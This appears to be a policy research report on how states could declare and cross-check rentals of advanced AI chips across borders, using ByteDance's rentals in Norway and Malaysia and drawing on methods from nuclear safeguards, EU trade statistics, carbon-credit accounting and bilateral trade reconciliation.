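The provider's published accounts can reveal more than the customer's. Nscale, a British cloud company, rented 2,304 B200 chips in Norway to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) attributes these figures to the Financial Times and adds that Nscale's filing for its stock-market listing doesn't name ByteDance. A supporting document lists Spring (SG) Pte Ltd as a significant customer, and *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000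 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) identifies that company as a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Norway could therefore have recorded a rental to a Singaporean firm through a British provider, while China could have learned of it only from ByteDance.

Invoices and payments are in money, and converting them into chip-hours requires the length and terms of the contract. According to Tan, the Chinese company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip. The price per available chip-hour is about $3.04 if the contract runs for three years and about $1.83 if it runs for five. An official who knew only the total payment and guessed the wrong term would overstate the quarterly chip-hours by two thirds or understate them by two fifths.

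Bank records of payments abroad show who paid whom and how much, but they can also miss payments made by a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries. If a subsidiary in Singapore pays a provider in Malaysia with money it earned in Europe, no money crosses China's border. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, according to The Decoder. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network recently withdrew a plan to collect identifying data on smaller cross-border payments, but stricter rules on small transfers would not help much, because a payment for thousands of chips is large enough to exceed any such threshold.

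Statistical offices also survey firms about the services they buy abroad. A renting state could use these surveys to identify which firms to question, but they have two drawbacks as a source for declarations. They normally report the combined value of rented computing and other computer services, so a firm's figure may include software support and data storage. They also assign purchases to the state where the buyer is resident, so Spring's rentals in Norway count as Singapore's imports, not China's. If the agreement assigns rentals to the state of the ultimate parent, the renting state needs a separate survey of its corporate groups, including their subsidiaries abroad.

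Whether the renting state can enforce such a survey depends on how the corporate group is structured. China can order a parent company in Beijing to report what its subsidiaries rent. The parent can usually obtain the contracts of a subsidiary it fully owns, but it may have no right to those of a joint venture in which it holds 30 percent. Chinese officials also cannot simply search a subsidiary's office in Singapore, and the kind of data-protection law that can block ownership checks may stop the subsidiary from handing over its files. The agreement would have to oblige the state where the subsidiary is based to permit the disclosure.

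Even a cooperative customer may not know which chips it rented or where they are. A firm that rents named servers knows the chip model, but one that buys computing power through a reseller may receive whatever chips are free that week, in any country, and its invoice may list only the amount of computing. The renting state can then declare a total for the reseller but not the host state, the site or the number of chips, unless its firms insist on these details in their contracts.

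### Owning chips and using them

A state that declares ownership lists the chips, their locations and their owners. A state that declares use lists who had access to the chips and, in the most detailed version, what those users ran. These declarations can give opposite impressions of the same chips. Aolani has stressed that its customers neither own its chips nor have any claim on them, so a declaration of Chinese-owned compute would leave out everything that ByteDance rents from Aolani.

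American export rules depended on the same distinction for most of 2026. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that licensing still depended on a firm's ultimate parent, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. An exporter therefore needed a licence to deliver chips to ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could lawfully use the same kind of chips in someone else's data centre until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

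A declaration of use is more sensitive than a declaration of chips. An inventory of 36,000 chips shows what their owner could do over several years. A log of the programs run on them could show when a laboratory began training its next model, how large that model is and whether a run failed. Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because Washington has more power to gather intelligence on computing inside the United States. If that is right, customers already choose data centres partly by who could monitor their computing there.

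Although the declaration row leaves out the programs, it can still reveal what a company is doing. A company whose entry rises from 2,000 chips to 30,000 for one quarter has probably trained a large model. States would therefore want some protection for these entries that they would not need for a plain count of chips.

### ByteDance's chips in Malaysia

The best-documented offshore rental in Southeast Asia shows how records are divided between the host state and the renting state. In 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, in 500 racks worth about $2.5 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, would supply the machines, and Aolani would own and operate them. ByteDance would use them for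 research and development. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025.

| Role | Company, according to the reports | State best placed to record it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Aivres | Malaysia | Import papers |
| Owner and operator | Aolani, with a Cayman Islands holding company | Malaysia | Inventory and operating logs |
| Data centre | In Malaysia, not named | Malaysia | Site inspection, electricity supply |
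| Contracting customer | Not named | Malaysia, and the state where the customer is registered | Rental contract, invoices |
| User's ultimate parent | ByteDance | China | Group accounts, internal contracts |

Malaysia could have recorded nearly everything about the chips. If the whole cluster ran for a 90-day quarter, Aolani would have logged up to 77.8 million available chip-hours. Whether Malaysia could have assigned those hours to China depends on the name in the contract. In Norway, ByteDance contracted through a Singaporean subsidiary, and it may have done the same in Malaysia, although this is not in the reports. Singapore might then have had invoices for chips hosted elsewhere and used by a company it did not regard as Singaporean.

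China could have obtained ByteDance's figures from the parent company, but the people using the chips may not be in China. ByteDance has sizable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, according to The Decoder, and wants the Malaysian chips for research outside China and for customers worldwide. A Chinese official who asked only about computing for projects in China could get an honest answer that left out the whole cluster.

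The Cayman Islands could identify the holding company but would have no reason to know about the chips. It is also unclear who was paying for them. Aolani told the Journal that it operated about $100 million of hardware, about 4% of the planned cluster's value. If ByteDance had financed the purchase, Aolani would still be the legal owner, but a state might reasonably want to know why a customer had paid for chips it claimed only to rent.

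Much of this remains unconfirmed. The Journal relied on people familiar with the arrangement, and Reuters could not immediately verify its report, according to TechNode Global. Nvidia raised no objection and said export rules allow companies to build such clouds outside the restricted countries. Aolani said it follows those rules. In their quoted statements, neither company confirmed the number of chips ByteDance would use or the terms of its contract.

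Aolani's later figures suggest that the plan had changed or fallen behind. In September 2026 it announced a total of just over 48,000 chips, including 22,000 that it expects to install in early 2027. The remaining 26,000 or so are too few to include the whole reported cluster. The new chips are also Blackwell Ultras, a later version than the B200s in the Journal's report.

In 2025, according to The Edge Singapore, an Nscale document indicated that the company would offer ByteDance 27,000 GB200 chips in Norway. The Financial Times later reported a rental of 2,304 B200s, less than a tenth as many. An inspector can use press reports to decide which companies to ask about, but numbers from negotiations can't replace a provider's logs. The same caution applies to the latest deals. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) describes agreements at different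 stages with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Tencent, for example, plans to lease about 6,000 chips in Indonesia.

### Counts by outside parties

Journalists and foreign governments sometimes know of rentals that neither state has published. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were increasingly training their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, in data centres leased from non-Chinese operators. Operators in Singapore told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since the United States tightened its chip embargo in April. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* summarises the report and treats the training of Qwen and Doubao on offshore chips as an allegation.

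Chinese law keeps private data in the country, so a company that trains a model abroad must do any further training on Chinese users' data at home. Chinese companies can also run the finished models at home on Chinese chips. The renting state's own records would therefore show an active AI developer with plenty of computing, but they might not show that the largest training runs took place in Malaysia.

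According to the Wall Street Journal, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech had remote access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan, who cites this report, also counts at least eleven Chinese entities with state links that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. This count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how much computing the entities obtained.

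In 2026 the enforcement arm of BIS began its own review, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg's reporting. The staff are compiling one list of countries where black markets move restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese firms use chips remotely, which was legal at the time. The review began shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as well as the latest American ones. A White House official had accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using more of them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

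The United States is neither the host nor the renting state in these cases, so its list would be a third record that could reveal a rental both states had left out. If Thailand and China both declared no rentals between them, their declarations would match, but Thailand's appearance on the American list would still be a reason to inspect Thai data centres. However, a list of countries contains no chip-hours, so it couldn't be used to check whether a declared 10 million should have been 12 million. The accusation against Moonshot is also unproven, and its author had not coordinated it with the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS.

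### Identity checks on cloud customers

A host state could improve its record of customers by making cloud providers verify customers' identities, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. American law requires such checks only in certain cases. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes them a condition for case-by-case review of licences to export the H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China and Macau. The exporter must send BIS a description of the buyer's checks and the list of remote users mentioned earlier. It must also verify that a buyer who rents out the chips will keep military users off them and will not transfer models trained on them to anyone the licence does not name.

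These requirements are fairly detailed, but they apply to chips in China and Macau, not to Chinese firms' rentals in Malaysia or Norway. The exporter also gets the information second-hand, from the buyer or someone else in the transaction. The rule of November 2026 does apply to data centres in third countries, where providers have to check who owns their customers to know whether they need a licence. Providers report the results to Washington, if they report them to any government, so the host state would need its own law to obtain them.

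Earlier proposals were broader. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the legal meaning of "export" to cover remote use of chips. If BIS then issued rules under the act, providers would have to verify that both the buyer and the end user were free to use the chips or had a licence. The House passed one version, which stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one.

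The most immediate objection is the work involved, most of which Tan expects to fall on providers because BIS already struggles to enforce the rules on physical chips. Foreign data centres might respond by buying Chinese chips, which don't carry these obligations. A size threshold would reduce the work considerably. Tan proposes strict checks for companies with known links to restricted firms and an audit whenever a customer rents more than a set amount of computing. For paired declarations, providers would need to investigate only the customers large enough to have their own row.

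Privacy is a more serious objection to monitoring than to identity checks. Cloud providers generally say they do not watch what their customers run, partly to protect confidentiality, although they are technically able to. The declaration row requires them to give a government their customers' names and owners, but not to monitor what those customers run. Some customers will have legitimate reasons to dislike this disclosure, such as wanting to keep a new project secret from competitors.

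The hardest problem is that a check on the customer may not identify the final user. According to Tan, a firm can evade the check by signing through an anonymous shell company, hiding its location behind a virtual private network or dividing a training run among several data centres. A provider that has inspected a Singaporean company's registration papers knows who signed the contract, but the papers may not show who controls the company or whether it passes the computing power on.

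The renting state can help identify the company behind a renter by asking the parent company. If China required ByteDance to list every subsidiary and reseller through which it rents chips, Spring (SG) would appear on the list, and Norway could find the same name in Nscale's contracts. Without the list, Norwegian officials would have to work out for themselves that Spring (SG) belongs to ByteDance. This works only if China asks for the list and ByteDance answers truthfully. A shell company that the parent left out would be as hard to trace as before.

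## Matching declarations and finding double counting and omissions

An international secretariat would be the natural choice to compare the host states' and renting states' declarations, since the states are to file without seeing each other's figures. Deciding which entries describe the same chips is harder than the arithmetic. The best evidence on how to do it comes from nuclear inspectors, who have matched states' reports for decades.

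### A table of every pair

The secretariat first adds up the declared rows for each pair of states, separately for each chip model. The pairs are directional, so Malaysia hosting chips for Chinese firms is a different pair from China hosting chips for Malaysian firms. With n states there are n × (n − 1) pairs, or 210 for 15 states and 2,450 for 50. Most pairs would be empty because few states host many chips.

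Each pair of states can have two figures, one from the host and one from the renter, and the secretariat has to distinguish a zero from a blank. A zero conflicts with a partner's declaration of 5,000 chips, whereas a blank means only that the state has not filed. Blanks are common in services trade statistics. According to the OECD, which fills the gaps in its own table with estimates, only about 65 economies publish any services trade by partner. A compute table should leave the blanks unfilled, because an estimate cannot confirm what a partner declared.

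The secretariat then computes the discrepancy for each pair and tests the sums. If an agreement charges rented chips to the user's state and leaves unrented ones with the host, each state's account is:

account = chips on its territory − chips rented to other states + chips rented from other states

When both sides of every rental declare the same number, the rentals cancel in the sum over all states, and the accounts add up to the number of chips that exist. Otherwise they miss it by a predictable amount:

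sum of accounts − chips installed = rentals declared by users' states − rentals declared by providers' states

The provider's state is normally the host state, but for a customer that knows only its reseller, it is the reseller's state. The right-hand side is the sum of the discrepancies for all pairs, so an excess in one pair can cancel a shortfall in another.

### Measuring a discrepancy

Trade statisticians mostly use one of three measures, which translate to compute as follows:

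signed difference = renting state's figure − host's figure

share of one side's figure = signed difference ÷ renting state's figure

relative absolute difference = |renting state's figure − host's figure| ÷ (renting state's figure + host's figure)

Alvarez, De Vera and colleagues use the second measure, which divides by the importer's figure, in *Bilateral Trade Asymmetries in Asia Pacific*. The OECD uses the third, as Linsi and colleagues did. The measures give very different percentages when the two records are far apart. In 2019 Singapore recorded $41.2 billion of exports to Malaysia, and Malaysia recorded $21.6 billion of imports from Singapore. The signed difference is −$19.5 billion, and its size is 90 percent of Malaysia's figure, 47 percent of Singapore's, and 31 percent of their sum.

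The signed difference is useful because it is in chips or chip-hours, the units in which an agreement's limits would be written. A positive value means that the renting state has declared too much or the host too little, but it does not show which. The signed difference can mislead when comparing pairs of very different sizes, since a gap of 1,000 chips may be trivial in a rental of 500,000 but is half of a rental of 2,000. Adding up signed differences is more seriously misleading, because gaps in opposite directions cancel.

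When the gap between two declarations is expressed as a percentage of one of them, the result depends heavily on which one is the base. Subtracting the host's figure from the renting state's and dividing by the renting state's gives −100 percent if the host declares 10,000 chips and the renting state 5,000, but +50 percent if the figures are swapped. The measure can fall to −900 percent or lower when the renting state omits nearly everything, but it cannot exceed 100 percent when the host does the same. If the renting state declares nothing, the measure is undefined because the formula divides by zero. For compute, the host's figure would usually be a safer base, since inspectors can compare it with the machines.

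Dividing by the sum treats both sides alike and works when one of them has declared nothing. But the result does not show which side declared more, and any rental that only one side declares scores 100 percent, whether it involves three chips or 30,000. A secretariat that ranked its inquiries by this measure would start with many trivial ones. It would do better to rank them by the absolute difference and use the relative measure to compare years or groups of states.

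To summarize the whole table, the secretariat should add up the absolute values of the discrepancies. Alvarez and colleagues put the total discrepancy among 15 Asia-Pacific economies in 2019 at about $867 billion, or 27 percent of the trade between them. They attribute about 39 percent of it to Hong Kong and another 11 percent to Singapore, both of which re-export large quantities of other economies' goods. States with many compute resellers could well account for much of the discrepancy in a table of rentals.

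### Chips counted twice and chips not counted

An invented example with three states shows why the pairs matter more than the total. All the chips are the same model and run for the whole quarter, so counting chips is enough.

State H has 100,000 chips. It declares that its own firms use 60,000 and that it rents 40,000 to firms from state R. State R has 50,000 chips on its own territory and uses all of them. It also declares 26,000 chips rented from H and 9,000 rented from a reseller in state T. State T has no chips. It declares 9,000 chips that its reseller rented from H and counts them as its own use because it treats the reseller as the final user.

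| State | On its territory | Rented to others | Rented from others | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| R | 50,000 | 0 | 35,000 | 85,000 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Sum | 150,000 | 40,000 | 44,000 | 154,000 |

Each state's own books are in order. H's home use and rentals add up to the 100,000 chips in its buildings, and T can name a source for every chip it claims to use. An auditor who visited the three capitals separately would find nothing wrong. Only the sum is off, by 4,000 chips or 2.7 percent, and the obvious guess is that two states have both counted the same 4,000 chips. That guess is wrong, as the table of pairs reveals:

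| Provider and user | Provider's state declares | User's state declares | Signed difference | Relative absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H to R | 40,000 | 26,000 | −14,000 | 21% |
| H to T | 0 | 9,000 | +9,000 | 100% |
| T to R | 0 | 9,000 | +9,000 | 100% |
| Sum | 40,000 | 44,000 | +4,000 | |

The last two pairs describe one chain. T rented 9,000 chips from H, and R rented 9,000 from T, but T never recorded passing them on, so the same 9,000 chips are counted in both T's account and R's. H says that R's firms have 40,000 of its chips. R acknowledges 35,000, of which 26,000 came directly from H and 9,000 came through T. No renting state's account includes the other 5,000.

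excess in the total = chips counted twice − chips omitted = 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000

The absolute values of the discrepancies add up to 32,000 chips, eight times the excess. If R had left out 9,000 chips instead of 5,000, the accounts would have added up to exactly 150,000, and a secretariat that looked only at the total would have found no discrepancy.

The figures alone don't quite prove that T's 9,000 and R's 9,000 are the same chips. T's reseller might have rented 18,000, passed on half, and failed to declare half of its purchases. H's individual rows would settle this, because the declaration has a field for the intermediary. If H lists T's reseller as the intermediary for 9,000 of the 40,000 chips, then T and R declared the same 9,000.

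The table also doesn't show which state made the 5,000-chip error. R may have left out a rental, or H may have rented out only 35,000 chips and used 65,000 at home. If each state were capped at 88,000 chips, R would exceed the cap in the first case, with 90,000, but neither state would in the second. To determine which happened, the secretariat has to break down the 14,000-chip discrepancy between H and R into its causes.

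### Control totals

The example takes for granted that 150,000 chips exist. A secretariat would need a control total for this, from a source other than the declarations. One possibility is to start from production, because few companies make advanced AI chips and they know how many they have shipped:

chips installed = chips produced − chips in transit or storage − chips retired

The subtractions are the least reliable part. A chip maker does not know when a customer scraps a server three years later, and cloud companies may keep thousands of chips in crates while they wait for a power connection. Production figures also cover the whole world, so the secretariat must estimate how many chips went to states outside the agreement. Smuggled chips remain in the total, but nobody knows which states they are in. The makers and the states must also count in the same units.

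In invented numbers, the makers have produced 165,000 chips, of which 5,000 are in transit or storage and 10,000 have been retired, leaving 150,000. If the retirements could be 3,000 higher or lower and the stored chips 2,000 higher or lower, the true number could be between 145,000 and 155,000. The accounts in the example add up to 154,000, which is within this range, so the check against production would not reveal a problem. The pairwise discrepancies would remain, because they do not depend on the control total. The uncertainty also grows with the stock of chips. At 5 million chips, an uncertainty of 3 percent is 150,000 chips, as many as the three states have together.

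The second approach is to count installed chips on site. Nuclear regulators have long paired records with physical counts. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, physical inventories confirm that a facility's accounting records are accurate and are the most reliable way to detect losses that build up slowly. For compute, inspectors could count the servers at one site and compare the result with all the rows the host has filed for that site. Such a count can be almost exact, and any difference can be traced to a particular building.

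If the declarations are in chip-hours, the host also has to report hours when chips were idle or out of service. H's 100,000 chips could provide 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. If they were down for 2 percent of that time and H's declaration had no line for downtime, 4.3 million chip-hours would seem to be missing, the equivalent of 2,000 chips running all quarter.

Both kinds of control total can reveal discrepancies that the table of pairs cannot. If H and R both leave out a rental, their declarations still match. But H will account for fewer chips than the inspectors count, unless it disguises the rented chips as home use. This check works only if the inspectors' count does not come from the same register as H's declaration.

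A count of chips by location has to be compared with a declaration by location, even if the agreement attributes chips to their users. Some states already report civilian plutonium by both ownership and location to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Japan declared that it owned 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2024, with 8.6 tonnes in Japan and 35.8 tonnes abroad, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). A world total that used ownership for Japan and location for the states storing its plutonium would count the 35.8 tonnes abroad twice. Because Japan reports both figures, anyone adding up the stocks can avoid this by using one basis throughout.

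### National totals or single contracts

The secretariat could ask each state for one total per partner or for every large rental separately. Totals per partner are quick to compare and reveal little about any company, but errors can cancel out within them, as they can in the grand total. If renting state R leaves out one contract for 5,000 chips and enters another of the same size twice, once under the parent company and once under a subsidiary, its total for host state H is still right.

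Matching by contract exposes both mistakes, because H and R each have one entry with no counterpart in the other's declaration. It also gives an investigator a company, a site and a quarter to ask about, whereas a gap between national totals identifies only the two governments. However, contract entries take more work to compile than totals, and a leak would be more damaging.

Contract matching also produces more false alarms, because two honest parties may divide the same business differently. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes software for nuclear shipments that allows for this. The receiver may record one shipment as one entry or several, or record several shipments as one. The same would happen with rentals. A provider that serves one customer from three Malaysian data centres would log three entries, while the customer would declare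 one, because it has a single invoice and does not know the sites. The secretariat would have to add up the provider's three entries before comparing them with the customer's declaration.

The prototype first checks that two records have the same batch name and chemical element, and that the sending and receiving areas correspond. A pair that passes starts with a score of 1 and loses points for differences in mass, date and number of items. Users can set how much each difference counts and how large a gap in mass or time to ignore; the initial setting for time was 60 days. If the score is too low, the software labels the match as partial and lists the reason. Frazar and colleagues tested this only on simulated records, so they could not measure how many real records it would match. They recorded the results on a blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared ledger, but note that ordinary software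 could do the scoring just as well.

A version for compute might require the same customer group, chip model and quarter, then deduct points for differences in chip-hours. In the earlier example of 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, the provider logged 2,116,800 available chip-hours. If China used the contract figure without deducting outages, it would declare 2,160,000. The two figures differ by 1 percent on the relative scale. A scoring system could accept this difference or flag it with the reason. A system that required identical numbers would report two unmatched rentals of more than two million chip-hours each.

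It is therefore sensible to match large rentals one by one first, then compare totals. Totals are still needed for small customers, which are combined in a single line and have no individual entries to match. Totals may also be all that states are willing to publish.

### How the IAEA matches nuclear shipments

When nuclear material moves, the shipper and the receiver each report the transfer through their governments, and the IAEA tries to pair the two reports, a procedure it calls transit matching. In 2016 the agency was receiving reports of about 900,000 transactions a year, about 500,000 of which were transfers within or between states (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching*, 2016). Software matched about 95 percent of the domestic transfers but only about 25 percent of the foreign ones.

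IAEA staff match the remaining reports by hand and question the state concerned if they cannot, so the low figure does not mean that three quarters of the material sent abroad went missing. But this takes a lot of work, and some transfers have remained unresolved for years or even decades. If a tenth of the 500,000 transfers were foreign, a share assumed for illustration, the software would leave 37,500 foreign and 22,500 domestic transfers for staff to resolve each year.

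Gilligan and colleagues drew their explanations from a meeting at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with officials from the United States, Japan, Canada, the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. They concluded that inaccurate reports, more than late ones, were the main problem. If a receiver renames a batch or enters the weight it measured instead of the weight the shipper declared, the software cannot match the two reports. The IAEA encourages receivers to give the shipper's batch name as well, with mixed success. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) point out in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names* that neither side was required to report the container number, which the software could also have used to link the reports.

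Transfers involving nuclear-weapon states are also harder to match because these states report many imports and exports voluntarily, under an arrangement that leaves much to each state's interpretation. A shipper may choose to report a transfer that the receiver does not, or leave out details that the software needs. Facilities within one state, by contrast, answer to a single authority, which can impose one set of codes and check the reports before sending them on. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 95 and 25 percent, although Gilligan and colleagues do not measure how much each cause contributes.

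Newer match rates do not seem to be public. Frazar and colleagues repeated the 95 and 25 percent in 2019, but took them from a 2017 study. Reporting has since improved. In May 2017 the IAEA opened a website for encrypted reports, which had users in 94 states four years later, according to *How the State Declarations Portal Provides A Secure Communication Channel* (Murray, Mock and colleagues, 2021). The portal warns users about likely mistakes and omissions as they enter data. The US reporting system has had significantly fewer false matching errors since the decision in June 2022 to adopt the portal, according to *Safeguarding the IAEA Communications Process* by Dessaules, Begley and colleagues. Their summary gives no percentage, however, and one country's experience is weak evidence of the worldwide rate. Outsiders cannot calculate that rate because the IAEA keeps states' accounting reports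 confidential. Even its own staff see only the reports of states they work on, according to *Advanced Algorithms for Scrutiny of Mandatory State Reports Declarations to the IAEA* (Mummah, Jackson and colleagues, 2024).

Every rental in a compute table would be foreign, so its designers should expect an initial match rate closer to 25 percent than 95. But the volume would be much smaller. If states filed 2,000 large rentals a quarter and software matched a quarter of them, 1,500 would remain. At an hour each, three full-time officials could deal with those before the next quarter's declarations arrived. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a compute table would still be workable with a poor match rate, though it would take more work.

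For nuclear shipments, Gilligan and colleagues recommend that receivers first report the shipper's batch name and weights, then enter their own measurements as corrections. This makes matching easier, and the corrections preserve the receiver's evidence. The remedy would have to change for compute, because a renting state that copied the host's chip-hours would no longer provide an independent record and might never file the correction. It would be better for the provider and customer to write a common reference code into every rental contract, and for both states to declare it. The code would identify the rental without revealing the hours.

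### Company records in the European Union

The European Union already links trade records across borders with such a code. Goods moving between member states do not pass through customs, so statistical offices collect the figures from the trading firms. Since January 2022, the EU's regulation on European business statistics has required each office to send the others the individual records behind its export totals. If a Belgian firm sells machine parts to a German one, Belgium's record of the sale includes the German buyer's VAT number, which Germany can use to find the firm in its own register.

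The importing state may use the exporter's records to check what its own firms report, or it may stop asking some of those firms and rely on the records instead. Relying on them spares businesses a lot of paperwork and is reasonable if the aim is consistent statistics. But it also removes the second record for those firms, without which the parties to a compute agreement could not find the discrepancies they would be looking for.

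EU tax offices make a comparison that is closer in purpose. A seller lists its sales to each business customer in another member state, again by VAT number, and the customer's tax office can compare the list with the purchases the customer has declared. The lists include many services as well as goods, so the method works even when nothing physical crosses a border. Every firm must have a number that both governments recognise. The codes for corporate groups in the model declaration would have to identify firms in the same way among states that share no tax system, and someone would have to keep the list of subsidiaries behind each code up to date.

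### Corresponding adjustments under the Paris Agreement

Climate policy has an accounting rule that resembles the account formula above almost exactly. Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement lets one state pay for emission cuts in another and count them towards its own target. To keep both from claiming the same cut, the seller adds the traded tonnes back to its emissions and the buyer subtracts them. These are known as corresponding adjustments:

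adjusted emissions = emissions − cuts bought and used + cuts sold

If a state that emits 100 million tonnes sells 5 million tonnes of emission cuts to a state that emits 200 million, the seller adds 5 million to its figure and the buyer subtracts 5 million. Their adjusted figures are 105 and 195 million, which still sum to 300 million. If the seller does not make its adjustment, the sum falls to 295 million because the 5 million tonnes of cuts are counted twice. Compute works in reverse, with the host subtracting the chips it rents out and the renting state adding them, but the adjustments cancel in the same way.

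The states party to the agreement adopted detailed rules for this in 2021, including an automated check for inconsistencies in the yearly figures. Four years later the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) was still building that check, according to its *Implementation of the guidance on cooperative approaches referred to in Article 6* (2025). It had finished a first version of a tool that checks the form of submissions, and planned to start in October 2025 on the part that checks their content for contradictions. The secretariat also lacked the money to procure the permanent reporting platform and was using an interim one, which held 17 initial reports on 39 trading arrangements.

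Review teams have meanwhile been comparing the reports with the rules and with what partner states have said about the same arrangements. Carbon Market Watch's *A tick the box exercise* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the teams had finished reviewing five of the 20 initial reports then available and had found inconsistencies in all five. In June, Carbon Pulse's *Pitfalls in Article 6.2 reporting* (2026) still noted inconsistencies in every review to date.

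"Inconsistent" here means that a report falls short of a requirement. The most common failures were missing explanations, for example of how a trade helps to meet the Paris goals or respects human rights. The findings that Carbon Market Watch describes are not about a seller and a buyer declaring different numbers of tonnes. The record so far therefore shows that states file incomplete reports when the questions on the forms are vague, but it is little evidence of how well the adjustments themselves would match.

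Carbon Market Watch campaigns for stricter rules, and some governments blame the failures on the system being new, but the group's complaints about timing are relevant to any mirror check. States may wait up to two years after authorising a trade before they report it. Switzerland completed a purchase of credits from a cookstove project in Ghana in July 2025, but in April 2026 the project's details were still only on a Swiss government website. Reports from the first round of reviews, in October 2024, appeared seven months later, although the procedure allows about four weeks. With similar delays, a compute declaration would be out of date by the time anyone had checked it.

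The reviewers' powers are also limited. According to a UNFCCC training manual, they can recommend how a state should address inconsistencies in its figures, including any the secretariat found in its check. They cannot impose a correction or a penalty, and they are not allowed to judge whether the information is credible.

A compute agreement could borrow the preliminary consistency check from the climate rules. UNFCCC negotiators strongly encouraged states to run their tables through such a check before submitting them, once the platform offers one. For compute, it could catch a missing chip model or a site code that does not exist, much as the IAEA's portal catches faulty entries. It should not compare the draft with the other state's declaration, because a state that could test its figures against its partner's before filing would soon learn how much it could leave out without creating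 a mismatch.

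## Explaining discrepancies that have innocent causes

Two honest states can declare very different amounts for the same rentals. Before the secretariat suspects either state, it should find out how much of the discrepancy comes from definitions, dates and resellers. Trade statisticians call this reconciliation. They list the likely causes, estimate the size of each and adjust the two records. The difference that remains is the residual discrepancy.

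### The UN procedure and the Canada-China study

The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019) recommends four steps:

1. Compare the two published figures, in total and by product, to see where they differ.
2. Find out how each state compiles its figures, including which partner it names, how it values goods and when it records them.
3. Estimate the effect of each difference in method, adjust both figures and calculate the remaining gap.
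4. If a gap remains, check the original customs declarations and, where necessary, ask the firms.

The worked example is trade between Canada and China in 2016, which a joint working group of the two governments studied in Statistics Canada's *Comparing Canada’s and China’s bilateral trade data* (2018). Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China, while China recorded only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. The $21.3 billion gap is 44 percent of Canada's figure.

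Most of the discrepancy between Canadian and Chinese trade figures comes from how the two states identify their trading partners. Canada assigns an import to its country of origin, where it was made. It also records the country of consignment, from which the seller sent the goods to Canada. If an American wholesaler buys a phone from a Chinese factory and resells it to a Canadian shop, the country of origin is China and the country of consignment is the United States. The factory may know only about the American buyer, so China records an export to the United States. Both states have followed the international rules, but the phone appears in Canada's imports from China and not in China's exports to Canada.

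About $20.6 billion of Canada's imports of Chinese goods came through other countries, including $16.7 billion through the United States and $2.6 billion through Hong Kong. Without these goods, the two records nearly agree.

Valuation can also create a gap, because exporting states normally record what goods are worth at the port of departure, while importing states usually add freight and insurance. Canada leaves these costs out of its import values, so its imports from China need no adjustment. China includes them, which added an estimated $1.2 billion to its recorded imports from Canada.

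When goods leave China in December and reach Canada in January, the two countries record them in different years. The working group estimated the net effect of this timing difference at only $234 million, or 0.5 percent of Canada's imports. Presumably the goods at sea when the year began largely offset those at sea when it ended.

After these adjustments and a small one for foreign goods that China re-exported, the UN Statistics Division arrives at $27.7 billion for Canada and $27.2 billion for China. The gap shrinks from $21.3 billion to $0.5 billion. The working group stressed that its adjustments did not imply errors in either country's statistics.

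### Why the amounts cannot simply be added

The working group's residual was $1.0 billion, twice the UN figure, although both calculations use the same data. They differ because the working group added the $234 million timing adjustment to Canada's imports, while the UN Statistics Division subtracted it. Goods that left China in 2015 and arrived in 2016 should be subtracted from Canada's 2016 figure, and goods that left in 2016 and arrived in 2017 should be added, so the right sign depends on which goods were worth more. The working group's timing estimates changed sign twice, from $260 million for 2014 to −$615 million for 2015 and $234 million for 2016, so one year's correction can't be reused for the next.

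The $20.6 billion for indirect trade has a more serious problem, which is that it counts all the Chinese goods that reached Canada through other countries, though not all of them caused a discrepancy. Some Chinese exporters knew where their goods were going, and China recorded $704 million of exports to Canada through Hong Kong. The adjustment removes all the goods that came through Hong Kong from Canada's figure but leaves the $704 million in China's, which makes the two records look closer than they are. Removing the indirect goods from both records leaves a difference of about $1.4 billion in direct trade, before any adjustment for re-exports or timing.

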